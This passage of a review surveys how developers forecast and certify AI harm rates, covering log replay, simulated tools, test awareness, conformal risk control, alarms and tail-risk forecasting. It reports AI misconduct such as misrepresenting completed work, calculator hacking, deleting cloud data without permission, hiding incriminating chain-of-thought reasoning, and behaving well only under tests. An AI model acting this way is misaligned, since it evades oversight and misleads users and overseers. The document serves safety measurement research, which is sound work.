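Outside researchers can't see a company's logs, but they can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, which Seegmiller and Preum used to study changes in prompts. Those conversations are from 2023 and 2024, so they are two to three years older than the traffic in question. WildChat's users also agreed to have their conversations published, which may have discouraged sensitive requests.

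Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old public prompts therefore help estimate the rough size of a rate, but they help much less in judging whether a new model is safer than the last.

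*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In that study, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. To allow for errors of that size, a developer would have to keep the forecast below about 9% of the cap.

The average does not show how much larger the errors were for work with tools than for ordinary chat. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, replaying them with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at close to the real rate. A new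 failure can therefore appear on old prompts if those prompts trigger it.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Graders use this text to judge, for example, whether a model knew that a claim was false. Without it, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

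Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged responses to 10,000 prompts and flagged those it classified as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failings. However, a ranking can't show whether any model meets a cap, and a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models.

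### Replaying work with tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each call can depend on files, websites and earlier actions. Reconstructing all of these for a replay is hard, and letting an untested model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools instead. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had access to:

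- the original conversation, so that it could repeat the recorded result when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only connections to network services

To measure realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending as real 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Misconduct rates in the simulation were also close to the real ones when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks.

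This is a promising solution to imperfect replay, but it doesn't deal with new kinds of task. The original conversation is also a less useful guide when the new model acts very differently from the old one. If the new model tries an attack the old one never tried, it will receive invented results, which may be least accurate in the cases that matter most.

### Whether the model notices the test

Williams and colleagues wanted to see whether replay avoids the errors that arise when a model recognises a test. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real use, in replay and in conventional evaluations, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or from an evaluation.

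| Source of the transcripts | Identified as an evaluation | Model reasons about how it is overseen or graded |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Conventional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

Obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py, made the evaluations recognizable. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

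Replay removes most of these clues, but similar percentages don't prove that a model can't distinguish replay from real use. The question was whether a transcript looked like an evaluation, and a replayed conversation could look natural but differ from a real one in some other way. A classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to tell replayed transcripts from real ones, would be more sensitive. The comparison of real and simulated endings is close to such a test, but it covers only coding tasks.

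### Later use by OpenAI

OpenAI has reported replay results in system cards for new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats the method as a pilot and uses it mainly to check for large deteriorations. The card forecast that about 47 of every 100,000 responses would break the rules on harassment, and OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the product has further safeguards. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000.

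OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and says it sometimes gives significantly biased estimates. By the time of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed the replay software too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates. The missing comparison is a significant gap because repeated public checks of forecasts against outcomes are the main way to learn how much safety margin a cap needs.

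The replay itself seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 answered prompts from its own deployment, the rates in replay differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the model's own misconduct. These figures don't measure how well replay predicts harm on new prompts, because the replayed prompts and the real ones came from the same period.

For the GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI compared one replay with another rather than with real rates. If the replay always underestimates a category by the same factor, the error cancels out. For harassment in GPT-5.4, the replayed rate fell from 37.6 for the old model to 36.5 for the new one. Applying this 3% drop to the old model's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the same adjustment would have lowered the forecast for sexual content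 from 92 to 81, further from the actual 110.

The comparison suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, at a rate of 0.07% instead of 0.05%. OpenAI judged this acceptable. If the cap were 0.1%, the actual rate could be about 1.4 times the forecast before exceeding the cap.

OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay predicted more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use of the model. This is the second time replay has successfully predicted later behaviour, although some of the replayed tasks came from people already using an early version of the new model. The simulation was a little easier to detect than before. GPT-5.6 Sol, now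 acting as the judge, mistook it for the real ending 42% of the time.

In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. Since the graders of misconduct rely on this text, the fall in flags could be partly due to misconduct they missed. The AI news outlet Transformer also raised the concern that Astra might behave well only to pass OpenAI's tests. Replay is less prone to this problem than conventional evaluations, but the detailed measurements of test awareness in replayed chats come from GPT-5.2, an older model.

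## Can a cap be corrected or certified for new traffic?

A developer can correct a measured harm rate for a new mix of prompts, and can sometimes certify the result. But unless someone grades responses to new prompts, both the correction and the certification depend on the logged harm rates still being right. The main remedies require different information about the new traffic.

| Remedy | Needed from new traffic | Result | Main assumption |
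|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by category | Number of prompts in each category | An estimate | Each category keeps its harm rate |
| Weighted certificate | Ungraded prompts | An upper bound with a stated confidence | The same, plus overlap and accurate weights |
| Updating after release | A prompt grade for every response | Control of the long-run error rate | The grades are right |
| Grading a random sample | Graded responses | An estimate and a bound for the sampled period | Later traffic resembles the sample |

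### Reweighting by category

The simplest correction is to reweight each category's logged harm rate by its share of new traffic, as in the worked example. The developer has to sort the new prompts into categories but doesn't have to grade any new responses.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, apply the same idea to benchmark scores. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or only on the share of responses that pass or fail, which ignores how often users send each kind of prompt. They propose the correction

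exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category.

The table applies this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from the benchmark AIR 2024 and shares from WildChat.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
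| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The model refused violent and sexual requests at similar rates, but unrefused sexual requests are about six times as common. (The paper's own table appears to swap the last two results, but its formula and appendix both put sexual content first.)

The calculation assumes that benchmark prompts are typical of their category. A request for a love scene and a prompt written to break a rule may both count as sexual content but have very different harm rates. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be harmless. Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and offer the figures as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

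They also estimate the yearly cost of copyright failures for a platform with 1,000 daily users. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of jailbreak prompts about copyrighted material. They multiply this rate by the share of jailbreaks among real queries (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is roughly $10,000 a year. However, an expected cost requires the mean award, which is probably well above the typical one because awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions.

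A cap on average harm per response doesn't limit total harm, which also depends on the number of users. In a test of responses to teenagers in mental-health crises, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short 12.5% of the time in conversations about suicide attempts. But they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

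### Separate caps for each category

A developer can also set a cap for each category, based on the largest share of traffic the category might plausibly reach. In the running example, suppose the developer plans for up to 5% sensitive and 1% adversarial prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Logged harm rate | Category cap | Largest planned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | The rest |
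| Sensitive | 0.01 | 0.006 | 5% |
| Adversarial | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1% |

A model that meets all three category caps has an average harm of at most 0.94 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.006 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000988, just under the overall cap of 0.001. The model in the example passes the overall cap on the logs but fails two of the three category caps, so a developer using them would have found the problem before the traffic changed.

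The protection holds only up to the planned shares. If adversarial prompts reached 2% of traffic, a model that met all three category caps could still have an average harm of about 0.0015. The categories must also be fine enough to separate sensitive prompts from adversarial ones.

Category caps also require more grading. To show with 95% confidence that each category meets its cap, the developer would have to grade responses to at least 59 adversarial prompts, 498 sensitive ones and about 15,000 ordinary ones, and find none harmful. The developer would have to sort about 59,000 logged prompts by category to find 59 adversarial ones, but would not have to grade them all.

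### How conformal risk control works

Conformal risk control is a family of methods for choosing when a model should answer so that its error rate stays below a limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a version that controls the error rate with a stated confidence. Applied to harm, it works like this:

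1. Choose a score that tends to be higher when a response is more likely to be harmful. It doesn't have to be accurate.
2. Consider a range of thresholds. At each one, the system gives the response if its score is no higher than the threshold, and refuses otherwise.
3. Collect a calibration set of graded responses that played no part in building the score.
4. For each threshold, count the harmful responses that the system would have given, and compute an upper confidence bound on their rate.
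5. Use the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, refuse everything.

The bound applies to the harm rate among the responses the system gives. If refusals cause no harm, the rate over all prompts is no higher. The bound still holds with a poor score, but the system refuses more often.

Strict limits need many examples. If no response in the calibration set is harmful, 29 examples are enough to support a limit of 10% with 95% confidence, but a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. If one response is harmful, the 0.1% limit requires about 4,700.

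The guarantee requires the calibration examples and future examples to be exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition. If adversarial prompts become ten times as common, later prompts are more likely to be adversarial than earlier ones, so the condition fails.

Salem and colleagues show how much this can matter. They measured wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions, not harm, and set a limit of 10%. For the model Qwen3-4B, they chose a threshold under a standard prompt template and then changed the template:

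- With formal academic wording, 7.8% of the answers it gave were wrong.
- With a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% were wrong.

Recalibrating the threshold on examples with the reasoning template reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share of questions the model answered from 67.4% to 36.0%. The subjects of the questions hadn't changed, so reweighting by subject could not have corrected the error.

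In another experiment, Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it never did. The average error rate with the single threshold was 9.9%, so the excess was usually small. These difficulty levels were based on the same score as the threshold. When difficulty was defined by another model's score instead, the single threshold failed in 31% of trials and the separate ones in 2%.

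The full method, HG-CRC, arranges groups in a hierarchy and makes the confidence level for each group stricter, so that the guarantee covers all groups at once. In a test without a shift, Qwen3-4B with HG-CRC never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but it answered only 47.8% of questions. With the single threshold, it answered 84.9% and exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, more than the intended 5%. One likely reason is that choosing the most permissive of 100 thresholds favours those that look good by luck.

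### Certificates for a different mix of prompts

When only the mix of prompts changes, a developer can weight each calibration example by its density ratio. In the running example, each adversarial prompt would count ten times. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) traces this approach to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), who showed that these weights restore the guarantee of conformal prediction, a related method, when the ratios are known. Others have since extended the weighting to conformal risk control.

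In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratios, and grading new examples may help more than weighting old ones. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of exam questions and applied it to another. The model answered 28.8% of the new questions without weights and 37.7% with them. With a threshold calibrated on 500 graded examples from the new set, it answered 70.4%. With only 25, it answered none, because even 25 correct answers are too few to support a 10% limit at 95% confidence.

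*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses bounds of this kind to choose a system prompt. It computes an upper bound on a measure of risk, such as the mean loss or the CVaR, for each candidate prompt and keeps the candidates whose bound is below the limit. It also extends some of the bounds to prompt shift, using graded old examples and ungraded new ones. For example, a hospital might have graded summaries of another hospital's clinical notes but only ungraded notes of its own, which cover a different seasonal mix of illnesses.

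The risk measure has to reach far enough into the tail to capture rare harms. One of their examples limits the 80th percentile of toxicity. In the running example, if grades are only 0 or 1, fewer than 1% of responses are harmful both before and after the shift, so the 80th percentile would be zero each time even though average harm rises sixfold.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* addresses a different problem, possible disagreement between an automatic grader and people. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) have the model write several answers to each prompt and discard those with high automatic scores. They use human ratings to choose the cut-off, so that a bound on the average of the worst outcomes stays within the limit. If no answer passes, the system declines to respond.

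The guarantee holds however badly the automatic scores match the human ratings, but a poor match makes the system discard more good answers. It is a large-sample result, and its proof assumes that all prompts come from one distribution and that ratings vary continuously, so the proof doesn't cover grades of 0 or 1. The method can correct for a poor grader, but without weights or new ratings it doesn't protect a cap against a shift in prompts.

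### Certificates that can be refused

A system can meet almost any limit on harm by refusing nearly every request. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore require a certificate to cover two promises about new traffic: at most a share α of the given answers are wrong, and the system answers at least a share β of the prompts. Their method needs graded examples from the logs and ungraded prompts from the new traffic. It works in four steps:

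1. Sort both sets of prompts into categories fixed in advance, and estimate each category's density ratio.
2. For each threshold, compute a weighted upper bound on the error rate, with an extra margin for mistakes in the estimated ratios.
3. Compute a lower bound on the share of new prompts that the system would answer.
4. Certify a threshold that passes both tests. If there is none, issue no certificate and report which test failed.

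The method assumes that the density ratio has a known upper limit and is the same for every prompt within a category. Liu and colleagues prove that some assumption beyond the upper limit is necessary. If a developer knows only the limit, no valid method can reliably certify every achievable target, however much data the developer has.

The assumption fails when a category merges sensitive and adversarial prompts, because their density ratios differ. Liu and colleagues simulated hidden differences like this by making the ratio and the error rate vary together within a category. The method then produced false certificates without warning.

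In 1,024 simulated settings that met the assumptions, the method issued no false certificates, but it certified a threshold in only eight. A version that knew the true ratios certified one in 583. In one setting, certifying every time took about 16,000 examples with known ratios and about a million with estimated ratios. Halving the slack, here the gap between the required share of answers and the largest achievable share, also roughly quadruples the number of graded examples needed.

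Liu and colleagues also tested the method on real data. They calibrated two models on questions about Wikipedia articles and applied the method to questions about news articles. Certification required that at most 10% of answers be wrong and that the models answer at least 60% of questions. The method did not certify the models in any of the 2,000 runs.

Correct answers to the news questions later suggested that the refusals were right. To keep its error rate at or below 10%, Llama-3-8B could answer only about 5% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact issued a certificate for Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, although 27.8% of the answers were wrong.

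A developer who gets no certificate can check which test failed, collect more data or relax a requirement. The test used a 10% limit on wrong answers. A harm cap of 0.1% would probably need far more graded examples, because harmful responses are so rare.

### Updating a threshold after release

A developer who receives grades during deployment can keep adjusting the threshold. In Opoku and Banahene's method, PromptShift-CRC, the system predicts a ceiling for each response's harm score and counts an error if the actual score is higher. A high ceiling can trigger a precaution, such as refusing or sending the response to a person for review. After each response, the method updates the error level that it uses to set the next ceiling:

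new level = old level + γ × (target − error),

where the error is 1 or 0 and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.02, an error lowers the level by 0.018, which raises the next ceiling, and each response without an error raises the level by 0.002. One error thus cancels out nine successes, which keeps the long-run error rate near 10%. This works for any sequence of prompts, even one that an attacker chooses.

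The method also gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, or to recent prompts if none do. Opoku and Banahene prove that these weights don't affect the long-run guarantee, which comes from the update alone. They also tested whether the weights help just after a shift.

In one test, GPT-2 continued 4,000 opening passages from RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic classifier graded the continuations for toxicity. The researchers grouped passages of similar toxicity into blocks, so each new block brought a sudden shift. Just after a shift, 14.4% of responses exceeded the ceiling when it stayed fixed, compared with 9.5% under PromptShift-CRC. The same update without similarity weights gave 10.0% with a short window of past prompts and 9.3% with the longest.

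In the experiments, PromptShift-CRC stayed within 0.55 percentage points of the simpler method at equally tight ceilings. Its main advantage was that the developer didn't have to choose a window. Another existing method, DtACI, did as well or better in most settings.

The guarantee covers errors in the ceiling, not average harm. A system that always predicts the maximum harm score makes no errors but gives the developer no useful information. Rare harm also makes the long-run guarantee slow to take effect. With a target error rate of 0.001 and the same step size, it guarantees an error rate within 0.0001 of the target only after about 510,000 graded responses. Before then, and in any short period, the error rate can be much higher.

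### Guarantees at every point in time

A guarantee about long-run average error is of little use to a hospital whose contract limits errors from the first day. Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose a method for such cases in *Conformal Selective Acting*. In their example, a medical assistant's answers go through automatic checks on dosages, contraindications and citations, and at most 5% of released answers may fail.

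The method keeps a running total of the evidence for each of several thresholds. Each total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the threshold is safe. If the threshold is unsafe, the bets are unfavourable, and the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This bound follows from Ville's inequality and holds however often the hospital checks the total. The method uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence and refuses everything until there is one.

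The resulting bound holds at all times with high probability. It is 5% plus an allowance that shrinks as the number of released answers grows. Khosravi and Huo don't give the constant in this allowance, but if it were 1, the allowance after 1,000 released answers would be at least 7 percentage points, more than the hospital's whole budget.

The method also assumes that changes between planned resets are limited, so a sudden wave of new jailbreaks could make an old certificate wrong. It needs a reliable verdict on each answer, too. The method is most useful when verdicts come soon after release, because if they came before, the hospital could block every answer that failed. The guarantee excludes harm that the automatic checks don't cover.

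### Alarms for harmful shifts

A developer can reverse the bet to get an alarm that responds to rising harm and not merely to unfamiliar prompts. For graded responses with harm scores c₁, c₂ and so on, the running total after t responses is

E_t = [1 + λ(c₁ − τ)] × … × [1 + λ(c_t − τ)],

where λ is the size of the bet. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 20. As long as the expected harm of each response is at most τ, the probability of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%.

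In the running example, the bet that best detects the shift is λ ≈ 2.6. Each harmful response then multiplies the total by 3.6, and each harmless one reduces it by about 0.26%. Three harmful responses among the first 300 would set off the alarm. The exam season, which slightly lowers average harm, would be no more likely to set it off than ordinary traffic.

An alarm can limit how long a violation lasts but can't prevent it. At the new harm rate of 0.0036, the alarm takes at least about 1,500 graded responses on average to go off. If the developer grades one response in 1,000, users will have received about 1.5 million responses by then, including about 5,400 harmful ones. If grades arrive a week late, the harm continues for another week.

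Showing that a cap holds takes longer than detecting a large violation. With the logged average of 0.000588, a bet that harm is below 0.001 would need at least 30,000 graded responses on average to reach the same level of evidence. A developer may therefore have to wait a long time after a release before the absence of an alarm is much evidence that the cap holds.

### Grading new traffic

The most direct remedy is to grade a random sample of responses to new prompts. For the sampled period, this requires no assumptions about overlap or stable harm rates. In the running example, the developer would expect about 14 harmful responses in a random sample of 4,000. The standard error of the average would be about 0.00095, small enough to show that the average is above 0.001.

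The developer can get a more precise estimate by sorting new prompts into groups and grading more from the risky ones. The best division of 4,000 grades is roughly 1,980 ordinary, 1,050 sensitive and 970 adversarial prompts. Weighting each group's harm rate by its share of new traffic gives a standard error of 0.0003, the same as grading about 40,000 random prompts. The developer would have to sort about 97,000 prompts to find enough adversarial ones. Sorting errors make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as the developer chooses prompts at random within each group and uses the groups' actual shares.

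Grading the text is not enough if the harm occurs after the user reads the answer. Harm rates in the logs can then be misleading, because users choose which model to use. Suppose that 1% of careful users and 5% of careless users are harmed, whichever of two models they use. If careful users make up 80% of the first model's users and 20% of the second's, the logs show harm rates of 1.8% and 4.2%. The second model looks more than twice as harmful, although the models are equally safe.

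Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose combining three sources of data to avoid this error:

- A small experiment assigns users to models at random and records the outcomes. It shows how the outcome depends on the prompt and the response.
- A replay generates each model's responses to recorded prompts.
- The logs provide a large number of outcomes from users who chose their own model.

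They prove that the experiment and the replay are enough to identify each model's average outcome. The logs can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison doesn't depend on them. In their tests on summarisation and coding, which measured answer quality, not harm, none of six ways of combining the data was always best. The results depended mainly on the size of the experiment and on how closely patterns in the logs matched the outcome of interest.

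For a harm cap, the experiment would have to include the kinds of harmful response that the replay produces, and a small experiment may contain none of them. The replay would also have to match the real product, and a mismatch was the main problem with OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking. The proof covers single responses, not long conversations in which the user reacts to the model. Jin and Syrgkanis also assume that the prompts in the experiment come from the same distribution as the prompts of interest. An experiment in March therefore estimates harm for March's prompts, and if the mix of prompts changes in April, the developer has to reweight the result or run another experiment.

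## What can logs say about rare harms and users who adapt?

Logs can lack harmful prompts for two reasons. Some harms are so rare that even millions of logged prompts contain few examples or none. Others come from prompts that people write only after seeing what a newly released model will do. Collecting more logs helps with rare harms, though often not enough, and it can't supply prompts that nobody has written yet.

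### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer grades n independent responses and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur calculates that a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. That is almost six times the cap of 0.001 in the running example.

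A result with no failures can easily be luck. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and one that causes harm once in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. Reducing that 95% to 5% would take about 30,000 prompts.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change the developer's mind. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the model's harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

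These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent. Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%. Logs have the same problem, because one user may send dozens of similar prompts.

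Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal, with five responses sampled per prompt. Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is what a cap limits.

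### How a rare harm can grow unnoticed

Suppose one logged prompt in 10 million asks for help with an exceptionally serious crime, and the model always gives it. These prompts contribute 0.0000001 to the running example's average of 0.000588. If they become 100 times as common, replacing other prompts in only 0.001% of traffic, the average rises to about 0.000598, still far below the cap. But over a billion prompts, the number of times the model helps with such a crime rises from 100 to 10,000.

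Grading even a million responses wouldn't be enough to detect the change in the average, because the standard error would be about 0.000024, more than twice the increase. A separate cap for this harm would stop milder harms from masking it. But to verify by the rule of three that the rate is at most one in 10 million, the developer would have to grade 30 million responses and find none harmful. Replay has the same limit. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

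### Forecasting the worst prompts

A model that refuses a request once may still comply if someone asks often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave only its most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

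Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They call a query's chance of producing a given behaviour its elicitation probability. This is the same as h(x) if the grader scores that behaviour 1 and everything else 0. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small evaluation set.
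2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions, but not all. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each further tenfold step in rarity also multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The forecast threshold is then about 0.2% for one query in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000.

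Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

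Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but is lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times as large as the evaluation sets.

The method assumes that the evaluation queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied growth in the number of queries, not changes in the kinds of queries, and they warn that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

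### Forecasts when the prompts differ

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast is too low if the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of prompt with a much higher risk, because the line then describes only the other prompts. This can happen without any shift, since a small sample may miss the rare kind by chance. On real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

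They also tested a shift in prompts directly. They instructed a small model never to reveal a password, then used several families of prompts to try to extract it. When the evaluation sets contained only the mildest family and the later prompts came from the others, the forecast's squared error on a logarithmic scale rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be very close by standard distance measures and still differ enormously in their most extreme values. A developer who finds almost no overall difference between old and new prompts therefore can't assume that the worst ones are similar too.

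The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, and by almost as much under the shift. But training for the shift required samples of the later prompts, which a developer usually doesn't have before release.

### Oversampling risky prompts

As with new traffic, a developer can grade more of the risky prompts in the logs and weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. A prompt that is 1,000 times as common in the sample as in the logs gets a weight of 1/1,000.

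Suppose a filter flags one prompt in 10,000 and catches all of the one-in-10-million prompts described above. Out of a billion logged prompts, it would flag 100,000, including about 100 of the dangerous ones. Grading all the flagged prompts would estimate the rate of this harm with a standard error of about 10%. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would have a 1% chance of containing a dangerous one.

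The correction works only for prompts that had some chance of selection, so the estimate leaves out any kind of harm the filter misses. The developer can also grade some unflagged prompts, but the rule of three applies to that sample. If the developer graded 100,000 and found no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate among unflagged prompts would be about 0.00003, which is still 300 times the rate of the rare harm.

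Angell and colleagues oversample harmful answers instead of risky prompts. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. To estimate how likely the original model is to give a harmful answer, they sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer the original can. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

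Small changes in wording can greatly alter a prompt's harm rate, so a rate measured for one exact prompt may not hold for a reworded version. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without trying to get past any safeguards. For one question, the most harmful rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%, a factor of about 200,000, even though the subject and intent were the same.

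*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures without access to the model's internals, by working towards the failure in stages. For example, one could keep the most extreme tenth of prompts, generate more at least as extreme, keep the most extreme tenth of those, and so on. If half the prompts cause the failure after three such stages, its estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 0.0005.

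They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive responses, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The results varied substantially with the prompt distribution, which they built artificially from another model's vocabulary. They therefore offer the probabilities for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the failure.

### When users respond to the model

Reweighting and forecasting treat the new traffic Q as fixed, whatever model the developer releases. But people choose their prompts partly according to how the model answers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of feedback. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and they judge each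 model on the data it brings about. Applied to a cap, the requirement becomes

E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ, with x ∼ Q_π and y ∼ π(· | x),

where Q_π is the traffic that the model π brings about. Replay measures something else, the new model's harm on traffic that the old model brought about.

The density ratio is now Q_π(x)/P(x), which can differ from model to model. A developer who estimates it before releasing a model has only seen traffic under earlier models, so the estimate may not hold after the release.

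In the running example, suppose a new model cuts the harm rate of adversarial prompts from 0.3 to 0.1. On the old traffic, average harm would fall from 0.000588 to 0.000388. But if every attacker keeps trying until an attempt works, the average number of attempts rises from 3.3 to 10. This triples the number of adversarial prompts, and average harm is about 0.000587, almost the same as with the old model. If attackers instead gave up sooner because the new model refused more often, average harm would fall further than replay predicts.

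In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much replay can miss. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to the image generator DALL-E 2 or to one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3, and asked them to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies. When the researchers gave DALL-E 3 the prompts written for DALL-E 2, only 51% of the improvement appeared, and the rest came from people changing their prompts. The experiment measured similarity to a picture, not harm, and a cash bonus encouraged people to keep improving. Attackers have their own reasons to persist, so a similar effect on harm is plausible.

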